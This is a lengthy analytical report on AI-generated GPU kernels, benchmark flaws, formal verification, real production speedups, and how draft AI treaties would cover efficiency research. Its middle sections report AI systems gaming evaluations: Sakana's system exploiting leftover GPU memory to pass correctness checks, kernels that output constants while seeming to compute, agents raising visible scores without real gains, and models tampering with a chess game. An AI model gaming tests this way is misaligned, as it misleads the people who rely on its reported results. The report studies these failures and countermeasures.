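| All 250 | 1.34 | 1.49 |

Compiling makes some simple operations slower, which explains the high figure at the top of the right-hand column. On whole networks, where compiling helps most, the typical kernel was slower than the compiled baseline.

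### How the claims came apart

Sakana had published its kernels, so other people could run them. Within days, a user on X timed one with a claimed 150-fold speedup and found it about three times slower than the baseline. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code. The slowdown figure comes from Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of TechCrunch's report.

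Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the harness, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a post dated February 22, according to the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer*, it thanked an outside user, @main_horse, for discovering the problem. The statement gives few details of the exploit, but the Stanford lab describes a common hack of this type. The harness runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the right answers in GPU memory. The new kernel receives the same memory for its output and does nothing. The harness then reads the old answers and accepts them.

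Sakana already knew its system could do something like this. Before the correction, Halfacree had mentioned that the company threw out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Closing that loophole was not enough, and Sakana later said the system could also find other new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company promised a revised paper and added, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

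The memory exploit worked "in a number of cases" according to the statement, and "in a small percentage of cases" according to the amended paper by Lange and colleagues. The two descriptions are otherwise nearly identical, and neither gives a count.

The paper doesn't specify what the percentage refers to, so its wording may be accurate and still mislead. Suppose 1 percent of all candidates exploited the harness, independently of one another. With 40 candidates per operation, the chance of at least one exploit would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. A kernel that skips the work usually scores far better than one that does the full computation, so the search would keep it. Exploits in 1 percent of candidates could therefore determine the published results for about a third of the operations.

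According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

### The rerun of September 2025

Sakana's replacement paper appeared in September, and its abstract is now on the web page where the company first announced the system. Lange and colleagues ran a revised system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's two easier levels and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed. These were new kernels, so the results don't show how many of the February kernels were valid. The 1.49x is an average over the remaining tasks, while February's 1.52x was a median over successes, so their closeness is a coincidence.

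Their lists of flawed tasks contain 88 of the 200. If 3.13 is the plain average speedup over all 200 tasks, the 88 excluded tasks averaged about 5.2. A few extreme kernels can account for much of such an average. For example, a single speedup of 124 adds 0.62 to an average over 200 tasks.

In the paper's example, the task ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one entry, so the output is always 1, whatever the input. The system's kernel writes this constant and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code contains the loops for the earlier steps, including a three-dimensional convolution, but never uses their results. Someone skimming the code could mistake it for a full implementation.

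In another example, the kernel is legitimate. The task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The benchmark's PyTorch code builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and runs a full matrix multiplication. The new kernel multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, which gives the right answer and is 51 times as fast.

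Checking against the hardware limit wouldn't catch this. With 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers, the full multiplication takes an H100 at least 2.05 milliseconds. Reading one matrix and writing the result takes at least 0.04 milliseconds, about 51 times less. The speedup is possible and the output is correct, but the baseline is unreasonable because an engineer could get nearly the same gain with one line of PyTorch. Lange and colleagues classify this kernel as "cheating", which seems harsh.

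The distinction matters for the headline figure. By a count of the paper's tables, 62 of the 88 tasks are listed only because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the baseline inefficient or found redundant steps in it. The other 26 fail at least one numerical test, for example because the output hardly changes when the input does. People do write inefficient PyTorch code, and a system that cleans it up is useful. The lower average is a better guide to what the system adds for a competent engineer, but it depends on Claude's opinion of what such an engineer would have written.

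These lists cast doubt on the speedups in the February paper. It highlights eight kernels from the two easier levels, and six of them, including all three with a speedup above 50x, are for tasks that the September paper calls compromised. One of those three tasks normalizes its data to have an average of zero and then takes the average, so the result is always zero.

The September paper introduced the benchmark robust-kbench to replace the old tests. It runs each kernel with several sets of starting values and input shapes, times it in more than one way, and includes backward-pass operations. Its tasks come from a small image classifier, from ResNet-18 and from Llama, a family of language models. The best forward-pass speedups on these tasks were about 2.5x.

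The team also timed some kernels on shapes that the search hadn't used. Kernels for a block of ResNet-18 kept their speedup, but those for layer normalization and for a simple layer of the image classifier lost some of theirs. A speedup can therefore be real for one shape and smaller for others, even when no exploit is involved.

### Repairing KernelBench

Warnings about KernelBench were public before Sakana's announcement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) on February 14, six days before the date on Sakana's paper. METR had used a filtered version of KernelBench to study how well models write kernels, partly because automating such work could speed up AI development. According to the Stanford lab, METR filtered out 43 of the 250 tasks. These included tasks whose output was close to zero, barely varied between random inputs,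 or was uniform along a whole dimension. METR also removed tasks with formulas that reduce to a constant, and tasks with recurrent networks that carried their internal state from one call to the next.

Lange and colleagues knew of METR's filters but kept all 250 tasks to compare their results with earlier ones. They wrote that they had instead checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and for trivial code. This kind of check is weak against a flawed task: if the correct output is always the same constant, a kernel that just writes that constant is accurate on every input of the right shape.

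The Stanford lab later fixed the benchmark. It rearranged sequences of steps that canceled one another out, such as a softmax after an average that left only one number. It also resized the tasks in the two easier levels to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100, and let users draw test inputs from several distributions instead of only the standard normal.

The lab disagreed with METR about some tasks and kept redundant or unusual operations where they reflect common practice or bring out difficult cases. Either keeping or removing such operations is defensible. A benchmark of clean code measures what a system adds to expert work, while one with some waste is closer to the code people actually run. A speedup on one kind of benchmark therefore doesn't imply the same speedup on the other.

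### How often optimization misleads

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the ICLR machine learning conference, measured how often agents improve their scores without improving their programs. Agents built on three frontier models, in five configurations, optimized code against a visible set of evaluations, and the researchers then scored the results on a hidden set. The visible score improved and the hidden one didn't in 73.8 percent of the optimizations on KernelBench and 46.8 percent of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems.

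The researchers call all of these cases reward hacking, a broader use of the term than usual. Their definition includes a kernel whose tile sizes suit only the visible shapes, which most people would not call cheating. The 73.8 percent is therefore a good estimate, for these agents and tasks, of how often someone who trusted the visible score would be wrong, but a poor estimate of how often agents exploit a harness.

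Longer searches made the problem worse, so using more computing power on a search doesn't make its result more trustworthy. After 10 steps of optimization, 26.4 percent of cases showed the gap between visible and hidden scores, and after 100 steps 57.8 percent did. If every step carried the same independent risk, the share would have reached about 95 percent after 100 steps. It grew more slowly than that, possibly because some tasks offer less to exploit.

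The study also tested asking the agent to criticize its own work, either at random moments or after a suspicious jump in the score. On KernelBench, this lowered the hacking rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some setups. On ALE-Bench, it had no consistent benefit and increased hacking in some settings.

Stricter benchmarks have brought the reported speedups down. Meta's KernelBench-Verified lets the baseline use TF32 and tests kernels on hidden input distributions. With these changes, the best frontier model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so on average its kernels were slower than PyTorch. The figures come from Turing, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. They don't separate the effect of changing the baseline from that of the hidden inputs.

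SOL-ExecBench, another benchmark from 2026, takes its problems from production and emerging AI models. It measures kernels against the hardware limit, so the score doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. A kernel that takes 0.2 milliseconds for the BF16 multiplication above reaches 69 percent of the limit, whether the PyTorch version took 0.25 milliseconds or 25. The harness still has to check the kernel's output and time the kernel properly.

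### Proving kernels safe

Formal verification proves a property for all inputs that meet stated conditions, not only the inputs that someone tests. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) applies formal verification to memory safety and thread safety. A memory-safe kernel never reads or writes outside its own data. A thread-safe kernel has no races, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes, and the result depends on which access happens first.

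KernelArmor, from Nvidia and Stanford, combines a language model with an older verification tool called VerCors. It works in steps:

1. A conventional program translates the CUDA code into a form that VerCors can process.
2. A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the experiments, adds annotations. They state what the kernel requires of its inputs and which memory each thread may read or write at each point.
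3. Another program strips the annotations out again and compares the result with the original, byte for byte, so the model can't make the proof easier by changing the code.
4. VerCors tries to prove that every access is within bounds and that each thread has permission for it. If the proof fails, the model revises the annotations and tries again, up to 12 times in the main experiments.

The result is a proof, a potential bug, or no decision. The model can't alter the code, but it writes the conditions under which the proof holds, so the proof only covers inputs that meet those conditions. The proof also assumes that any outside library the kernel calls is correct.

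Chatterjee and colleagues tested 740 implementations containing 1,370 kernels. They proved 84 implementations safe (11.4 percent), found potential bugs in 582 (78.6 percent) and reached no decision on 74. The share proved safe depended heavily on where the code came from. They proved 25 of 28 optimized, production-grade implementations safe, but only 48 of 648 generated implementations of KernelBench tasks.

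More than half of the potential bugs are integer overflows. A typical case is a pooling kernel that computes a memory address by multiplying two sizes as 32-bit integers. With sizes of 65,536 and 32,768, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest number such an integer can hold, and the kernel would access the wrong address. Data of that size would fill at least 8.6 gigabytes, which is unusual but fits on an H100. Another 30 percent involve data that starts at a memory address the kernel wasn't written to handle.

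A kernel with bugs like these is still faster at the sizes the benchmark tests, and its output at those sizes may be correct. But the bugs mean that a correctness check at a few sizes is a poor basis for adding the kernel to a general library.

A further experiment tested whether requiring safety proofs makes kernels slower. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 optimized 11 KernelBench tasks over eight rounds, with seven runs per task. In one version, the agent kept the fastest kernel that passed the usual tests. In the other, a new best kernel also needed a safety proof from KernelArmor, and the agent was told why any kernel was rejected.

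With the proof requirement, all 77 runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could verify, compared with only 12 without it. The average speedup under the requirement was 99 percent of what the unrestricted agent achieved. One kernel was 6.4 times as fast as PyTorch, but KernelArmor rejected it because multiplying two sizes could cause an overflow. The agent produced a safe version of the same design in the next round. Many of the repairs were similar, such as using a 64-bit integer, and had no measurable effect on speed.

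Checking only at the end worked much worse. Keeping just the verified kernels from the unrestricted runs left none in 46 of the 77, and the kernels left in the other runs were often slow versions from early rounds. Verification inside the loop took time, though, with a median of 12 minutes per check and about an hour and a half in a typical run. In 13 runs, KernelArmor also rejected a faster kernel than the one the agent ended with, mostly because it couldn't complete a proof or didn't support a library call.

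A proof of memory and thread safety wouldn't expose an exploit like Sakana's, because a kernel that does nothing and leaves old answers in memory accesses no forbidden address and has no races. Other researchers are working on proofs that the output is right. Chatterjee and colleagues cite KuiperBench, in which agents wrote functionally verified implementations of all 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench, and a project by Browne and colleagues that proves properties of 32-bit arithmetic in the proof checker Lean. Even with a complete proof of correctness, the baseline and the timing would still need checking.

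### Do stronger models cheat less?

The evidence that stronger models cheat more is indirect. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems, told several models to beat a strong chess program. The two stronger models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it, as Clark recounts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason this way, did so only when the researchers prompted them to. All four models are now old, and developers have had time to train against such behavior, so the result may not hold for current models.

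In kernel work, a fall in the number of known exploits would be hard to interpret. Engineers close the loopholes they notice, so the remaining ones are those they haven't noticed. The Stanford lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after each fix and are often harder to detect. It still advises people to read any high-scoring kernel themselves, even after all the automatic checks. Stronger models may produce fewer crude exploits because they can more often write kernels that are actually faster, or because the crude exploits no longer work. A test harness that misses the subtler exploits would show the same drop in either case.

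The word "cheat" may also suggest the wrong cause. Claude Opus 4.8 left unproved or unsafe code in most of its unrestricted runs, and none of the defects KernelArmor found appeared at the tested sizes. When success required a proof and the instructions asked for kernels that were safe on every accepted input, the same model wrote safe kernels that ran nearly as fast. It evidently had the skill, but the original score did not reward safety. That score would not reward a more capable model for safety either, and that model's mistakes would probably be further from the inputs the harness tries.

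Hidden tests are the best available way to tell honest improvement from better concealment, provided that evaluators keep the tests the same across models and developers never train on them. The fall from 1.43 to 0.88 on KernelBench-Verified is a bad sign, although some of it comes from the fairer baseline. So far, the evidence supports better concealment more than honest improvement.

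## How large the genuine gains have been

A company that puts a new kernel into production has a check on the speedup that a benchmark can't provide: its training runs should finish sooner, or its services should need fewer chips. The best-known results of this kind come from Google. Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, after Google had used some of its output for more than a year, and reported these gains:

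| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that picks tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | A rule written by Google's engineers | Kernel 23 percent faster on average, Gemini's training time 1 percent shorter |
| A compiled FlashAttention kernel for one model | The compiler's own optimized code | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
| The code that prepares that kernel's inputs and processes its outputs | The compiler's own optimized code | 15 percent faster |
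| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers | The rule then in use | 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity recovered |

Google's engineers or its compiler had already optimized these baselines, so a 23 percent speedup over them is more impressive than a much larger speedup over plain PyTorch would be. Only the first result concerns training, since the attention code belongs to a model that Google runs for users.

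AlphaEvolve's job-assignment rule reduces wasted computing capacity and does not involve kernels. When a machine runs out of memory, no further job can use any processors it still has free. The rule leaves less capacity unused in this way because it matches jobs to machines better. Google tested the rule in a simulator, then installed it in all its data centers and measured a similar gain.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. It found the tile-size rule through days of automated experiments. Google estimated in its announcement that the same work would have taken engineers weeks, and elsewhere that it would have taken several months.

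In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, called AlphaEvolve's efficiency gains impressive but wrote that Google had published too little to evaluate them in depth. He also asked how much human time, computing and trial and error the results had taken, including on failed attempts. Without that information, it's safest to read the table as a list of Google's best results, since AlphaEvolve may have failed to improve many other kernels.

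### Why 23 percent became 1 percent

The drop from 23 percent to 1 percent follows from Amdahl's law. In terms of a kernel's share f of the running time and its speedup s, the share of total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s).

For the Gemini kernel, s is 1.23 and the saving is 0.01, so f = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053. The kernel therefore took up about 5 percent of Gemini's training time. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes up far more of a language model's training time, so other kernels presumably did most of the multiplication. Even if this kernel had taken no time, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

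A gain of one percent can still be worth having. On the 29-day run with 1,000 H100s from the first section, it would save about seven hours, or 7,000 chip-hours, and raise utilization from 40 percent to 40.4 percent.

The same thing happened in a project by the coding-tool company Cursor and Nvidia. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes an attention kernel that is 84 percent faster than the one in FlashInfer, a library that experts had tuned by hand. In a system that runs the model Llama 3.1 8B, the new kernel shortened the wait for the first word of an answer by 3 percent. The kernel accounts for only 2 to 5 percent of the work of processing a prompt, so by Amdahl's law it could save at most 2.3 percent. Rounding or measurement noise could explain why the reported figure is slightly higher.

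To speed up a whole training run by a large factor, an optimizer has to improve many kernels, or the few that take up most of the time. Developers have usually worked hardest on those few.

### Production results in 2026

A year after the announcement, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure. Google now regularly uses it to help design its AI chips, and the next generation will include one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found a better policy for deciding what to keep in a cache, where similar work had taken people months. The Spanner database now writes 20 percent less surplus data to storage, and new compiler strategies reduce the space software takes up by almost 9 percent. The May 2026 report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1 percent reduction reported in 2025 is still the only public measurement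 of AlphaEvolve's effect on training a frontier model.

In July 2026, Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) mentions that Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the system to write kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory called this an encouraging first step but did not report a speedup figure.

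Meta has reported larger gains in production. Its system KernelEvolve writes kernels for the models that choose which ads people see. According to *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, the system raised the throughput of one ads model on Nvidia GPUs by over 60 percent, and the training throughput of another on MTIA, a chip Meta designed, by over 25 percent.

Amdahl's law gives a minimum for the share of each model's running time that the replaced kernels had taken up. At 25 percent higher throughput, the same work takes 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the time. If faster kernels were the only cause, the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced had taken up more than 20 percent of the original running time. For the model that gained 60 percent, they had taken up more than 37.5 percent. Google's tile-size rule affected about 5 percent of running time.

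The baselines were probably easier to beat as well. Meta's technical paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch for individual kernels. The 17-fold speedup is for a normalization step on MTIA, and far fewer people have written kernels for MTIA than for Nvidia's chips. The paper also lists a 4.6-fold speedup over "vanilla" attention in a Llama model, but an engineer would normally use something like FlashAttention there.

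Some of the benefit comes from writing kernels that a chip lacks, rather than from speeding up existing ones. Meta's ads models prepare their input data with more than 200 different operations. If Meta's MTIA chip has no kernel for one of them, that step has to run on separate CPU servers. For one model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Even a mediocre kernel for the missing operation can remove the delay, and it may determine whether Meta can use the chip for that model at all. Meta's team estimates that writing and tuning a kernel for each new platform takes a person two to eight weeks but takes KernelEvolve hours.

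### Gains over the best expert kernels

Researchers have also tested agents against the kernels that experts have tuned hardest. Kundu and colleagues had a single agent optimize the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100, which takes at least 0.138 milliseconds by the usual method. They gave it eight hours and a detailed guide to optimizing matrix multiplication on this type of chip. Its best kernel took 0.179 milliseconds, running at 766 trillion operations per second, or 77 percent of the chip's peak. The best result they measured for cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library, was 0.185 milliseconds, or 742 trillion operations per second.

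The agent's lead was 3.2 percent, on one matrix size. Part of the lead came from storing preparatory work between calls, which helps when a program repeats the same multiplication, as the test did. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that their kernel is faster than cuBLAS in general.

Nvidia's AVO got similar results for attention on the newer B200. After AVO had searched for seven days, Chen and colleagues compared its kernel with FlashAttention-4 and with the attention kernel in cuDNN, another Nvidia library. When each word could draw only on earlier words, as in most language models, AVO's kernel was 5.0 to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 but only 0.4 to 3.5 percent faster than cuDNN. Without that restriction, it beat cuDNN by about 2 percent on long texts, and on shorter ones the differences were within measurement noise. Engineers could already use cuDNN, so 3.5 percent is a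 better measure of what AVO added than 10.5 percent. The tests covered only the forward pass, which is less than half the work of attention in training.

AVO gained much more on operations that engineers have had less time to tune. For GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in a specialized open-source library.

Oliaro and colleagues achieved larger gains with an agent that answered people's questions as it worked. Their final kernels were on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on Nvidia's Hopper chips and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. These averages cover a wide range of cases, some of which the FlashAttention developers may not have tuned for. On input shapes taken from real models, the kernels were 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4.

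In the Cursor and Nvidia project, several agents worked for three weeks on 235 problems from SOL-ExecBench. Their kernels were on average 1.38 times as fast as PyTorch code that a single AI agent had already optimized. They beat this baseline on 149 problems and more than doubled its speed on 45. For matrix multiplication, Lin and colleagues report that the agents' kernel reached only 86 percent of cuBLAS's speed, but was up to 9 percent faster than cuBLAS for some small inputs.

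The size of a speedup therefore depends mostly on how much work people had already put into the code. Kundu and colleagues report an extreme example, a kernel for training models made of many specialized subnetworks. It is 291 times as fast as the benchmark's plain PyTorch version but only 1.13 times as fast as the optimized version, which is the relevant comparison for a developer with good engineers.

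### Alibaba's test on real workloads

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports a less favorable result. The team recorded what more than 10,000 of the company's AI chips were doing as they ran models for users. They used these records to build a benchmark of 30 operations in 440 shapes, weighting each operation by its share of the chips' time. Five operations account for about 64 percent of the weight, and one form of attention alone accounts for 36 percent.

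The best of the agents, which were based on six models, used GPT-5.5 and reached 10.7 percent of the hardware limit on the weighted score. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 5.9 percent. None of the six beat the kernels that Alibaba uses on its median operation.

The agents did far worse when arithmetic was the bottleneck than when data movement was. Claude Opus 4.7's median kernel reached 21 percent of the limit on operations dominated by data movement and 0.9 percent on those dominated by arithmetic. The heaviest operations in Alibaba's records are dominated by arithmetic.

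On the median operation each model got right, Claude Opus 4.7's kernel ran at 0.99 times the speed of Alibaba's production kernel, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times. Production kernels are therefore not ten times as fast as the best an agent can write. Alibaba's kernels can also be far from the hardware limit. Its attention kernel reached about 36 percent of the limit on one awkward shape.

The test was also hard in ways that have little to do with AI training. The agents had to write kernels for a single type of non-Nvidia chip in FlyDSL, an AMD kernel language that hardly appears in the models' training data. All the operations came from running trained models. Stronger models have been released since then.

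Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a workflow with profiling after every change, 298 example kernels and 244 documents on optimization, and tested them on three operations, with one shape each. Both models beat Alibaba's kernel on all three, by 6 to 31 percent. Both had previously been slower on all three, by a factor of about 30 in the worst case. Three shapes are too few to predict the result for the whole benchmark, but the agents' low scores seem to have come in large part from missing knowledge that a company can supply in writing.

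The best result for attention in that experiment, with a standard full-length input, was a 17 percent speedup. If an agent achieved that speedup on the heaviest attention operation, Alibaba would save about 5 percent of the chip time that the benchmark covers, again far less than the speedups in the headlines.

### The utilization ceiling

If a training run performs the same operations on the same chips, better kernels and compilers can speed it up only until every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. A run at 40 percent utilization could therefore become at most 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as fast.

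A real training run can't reach Kundu and colleagues' 77 percent, which is for one large multiplication repeated on one chip under ideal conditions. A training run also has to exchange data between chips, load text and carry out many small operations that leave most of the arithmetic units idle. If it did reach 77 percent throughout, it would run 1.9 times as fast as at 40 percent.

A gain of that size would matter to an agreement that limits chips. The hidden cluster of 16 H100s from the first section would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years and seven months instead of five years. Even at 100 percent utilization, which is unreachable, it would need two years.

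Algorithmic progress has no such ceiling in sight. At the threefold yearly drop in training FLOP that Ho and colleagues estimated, a speedup of S saves as much chip time as ln S ÷ ln 3 years of such progress:

| Gain | Speedup of training | Equivalent algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule in Gemini's training | 1.01 | 3 days |
| KernelEvolve on one of Meta's ads models | 1.25 | 2.4 months |
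| From 40 to 77 percent utilization | 1.9 | 7 months |
| From 40 to 100 percent utilization | 2.5 | 10 months |

Perfect code would therefore help less than a year of better methods, and a developer could get that gain only once. This comparison is rough because Ho and colleagues used data on language models up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since. If the required FLOP only halved each year, the full 2.5-fold gain would equal 16 months of better methods. If it fell more than threefold a year, kernels would matter even less by comparison. The two gains also multiply, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

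### Ways past the ceiling

The ceiling holds for a fixed chip, number format and set of operations, and developers change all three. An H100 carries out 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the ceiling.

New chips reopen the gap between what the hardware can do and what the code achieves. Oliaro and colleagues point out that each recent generation of Nvidia GPUs has needed a new version of FlashAttention, and that each version was reportedly 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the last. Such a rewrite takes expert teams months, so an optimizer that takes days lets a developer get the full benefit of a new chip sooner, with every generation. AVO took half an hour to adapt its finished attention kernel to a variant in which several parts of the calculation share data.

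This objection is strong as long as faster chips keep coming. It is much weaker under an agreement like the MIRI draft, which would also restrict work on more efficient chips. Meta's results on its MTIA chip suggest that existing chips with poor software could still gain a lot. But they are only indirect evidence about the large stocks of AI chips likely to be monitored under the MIRI draft, because MTIA is one company's chip and ads models differ a good deal from language models.

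An optimizer can also get past the ceiling by finding a method that needs fewer operations. AlphaEvolve's well-known method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49 is a poor example for AI training. Davis noted that it uses complex numbers, and that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. Applied to the ordinary numbers in a neural network, the method would need between 50 and 144 multiplications. Even without this problem, it would save only 2 percent of the multiplications.

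*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a better example, a task from Muon, which is a procedure for deciding how to adjust a model's weights during training. The direct method puts a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix through five steps, each with two multiplications that involve the full matrix and one that involves only a smaller, square matrix. An expert design works mostly on square matrices and uses the full one only twice.

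By a count of the steps, the redesign cuts the number of large multiplications from ten to four and raises the number of small ones from five to fourteen. A large one takes about 369 billion FLOP and a small one about 137 billion, so the total for each matrix falls by 22 percent, from about 4.4 trillion FLOP to 3.4 trillion. The design saves more FLOP by computing only half of each symmetric result. The answer is the same apart from rounding. Writing this kernel would have lowered the training FLOP only slightly, because this procedure is usually a small part of a training run.

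Human experts came up with that design. Li and colleagues tested agents on 26 tasks with and without such ideas. When the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, had a written explanation of the expert design, their final kernels were on average about 1.5 times as fast as those they produced without it. The agents could implement a better method once they knew it. On their own, they often didn't find one as good within 350 turns, though longer searches might do better.

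Some searches already change the model as well as the code. The payments company Klarna, a Google customer, used AlphaEvolve on the training of one of its largest models. The system went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Klarna's engineers as saying that it doubled throughput and improved the model's quality with "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried." Rewriting the architecture changes which operations the training run performs, so the utilization ceiling doesn't apply. Klarna's code was also probably much less optimized than Gemini's, and the throughput figure comes from a page advertising AlphaEvolve.

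The hardest objection to quantify concerns research. AI researchers test ideas by training small models, and faster kernels let them run more tests on the same chips. If, as an upper bound, the pace of algorithmic progress were proportional to the number of experiments, a 25 percent gain in throughput would turn a threefold yearly improvement into 3^1.25, or almost fourfold. After one year, the additional progress would be a factor of 1.3, more than the kernels' direct contribution of 1.25, and it would keep growing while the direct contribution stayed the same.

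The true effect is certainly smaller, because researchers also need good ideas and time to understand their results, and twice as many experiments rarely lead to twice as many discoveries. But optimizers can also supply kernels for new model designs. A design is of little use until it has kernels that run it at a reasonable speed, and Meta's team reports that missing kernels have delayed the launch of new models. An optimizer that writes them in hours lets researchers try designs they would otherwise have dropped as too slow.

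## Which efficiency gains the proposed bans would cover

Better kernels can cut a training run's time by anywhere from 1 percent to a theoretical maximum of 60 percent. The draft bans on AI research differ in the few words that determine whether they would cover such a saving.

### The wording

The broadest rule is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VIII restricts improvements to the "methods used to create frontier models" (the most capable models) that would increase the models' capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use." It sets no minimum size for the improvement. It also restricts distributed training, training methods for consumer hardware, research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, and work on better AI chips.

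A separate article defines the methods in question, listing network architectures, ways of selecting and generating data, parallelism strategies, training algorithms, and optimizers (training procedures such as Muon). The list doesn't mention kernels or compilers, but it is explicitly open-ended and also includes "other training methods." The closest entry is parallelism strategies, which divide a training run among many chips. Like a new parallelism strategy, a new kernel can make a run faster without changing the resulting model, so it would be odd to restrict only one of them.

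Scher and colleagues reworked this text for the agreement they published in November 2025. Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make compliance harder to verify. An improvement to general-purpose AI training counts if it would bring models significantly closer to superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build them. The agreement sets no numerical threshold for "materially," "significantly" or "dramatically."

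In their commentary on the same article, however, Scher and colleagues say the ban has to extend to work that could make AIs more capable and to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train." They call this "algorithmic progress," which is broader than the usual sense of the term, because a faster kernel can make training more efficient without lowering the training FLOP. The article and its commentary are hard to reconcile. My best explanation is an editing accident, but the only hint of one in the text is that the November agreement still defines "methods used to create frontier models," a phrase that its Article VIII no longer uses.

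An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, would cap the computing power used for training worldwide. Its definition of "algorithmic improvement" fits kernels better than either of the previous two definitions. It covers any advance in AI algorithms or techniques that lowers the computing, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI, and most kernel gains lower the time and the cost. But none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. States would have to prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and review that threshold at least once a year, while research into better methods would remain legal.

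Barnett (2026), who helped draft the November agreement, has since described the rule by its purpose. In the regime proposed in *The Closing Window*, states restrict research that would undermine the regime itself, for example by making the training threshold less effective. A faster kernel doesn't change the operation count, but it lets a small unmonitored cluster do more, so this test also leaves open whether the ban would cover kernel research.

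### Controlled and Banned research

Under both the book treaty and the November agreement, a Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Controlled research could remain legal, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prohibit Banned research and could not assist it anywhere else.

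Neither draft gives a criterion for the sorting. If Article VIII covers a tile-size rule, the sorting would determine whether Google has to submit the rule for review or stop looking for such rules. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses "restricted research" only for the Banned class and deliberately leaves open what belongs in it.

The outer boundary of the bans can also change. The November agreement is the narrower text, but the head of its technical body can broaden it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Under the book treaty, a council of fifteen decides on changes by majority vote.

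### Five test cases

The table applies both texts to five kinds of efficiency gain and quotes the words that matter most in each case.

| Gain | Book treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A tile-size rule that saves 1 percent of training time | Covered: "efficiency of AI development" | Not covered: "dramatically" |
| An exact but reordered attention algorithm | Covered: "efficiency of AI development" | Unclear: "computational resources" |
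| A kernel used only to run existing models | Probably exempt: "do not change the parameters" | Not covered: "training" |
| A kernel that makes training practical on consumer hardware | Covered: "consumer hardware" | Unclear: "specifically optimized to evade" |
| A weather simulation kernel that also speeds up AI | Unclear: "methods used to create frontier models" | Probably exempt, unless the gain for AI is dramatic |

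The commentary on the November agreement, read literally, covers all five.

AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. That isn't a dramatic gain, but its size doesn't matter under the book treaty. Google could argue that a general phrase like "other training methods" covers only things similar to the other items on the treaty's list, and that the list is about machine learning while choosing tile sizes is engineering. This argument looks weak because the list also includes parallelism strategies, which are engineering.

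FlashAttention reorders the attention calculation to move less data, and it gives the same result apart from rounding. If someone found a new algorithm of this kind after the book treaty took effect, the treaty would cover it for the same reason it would cover the tile-size rule.

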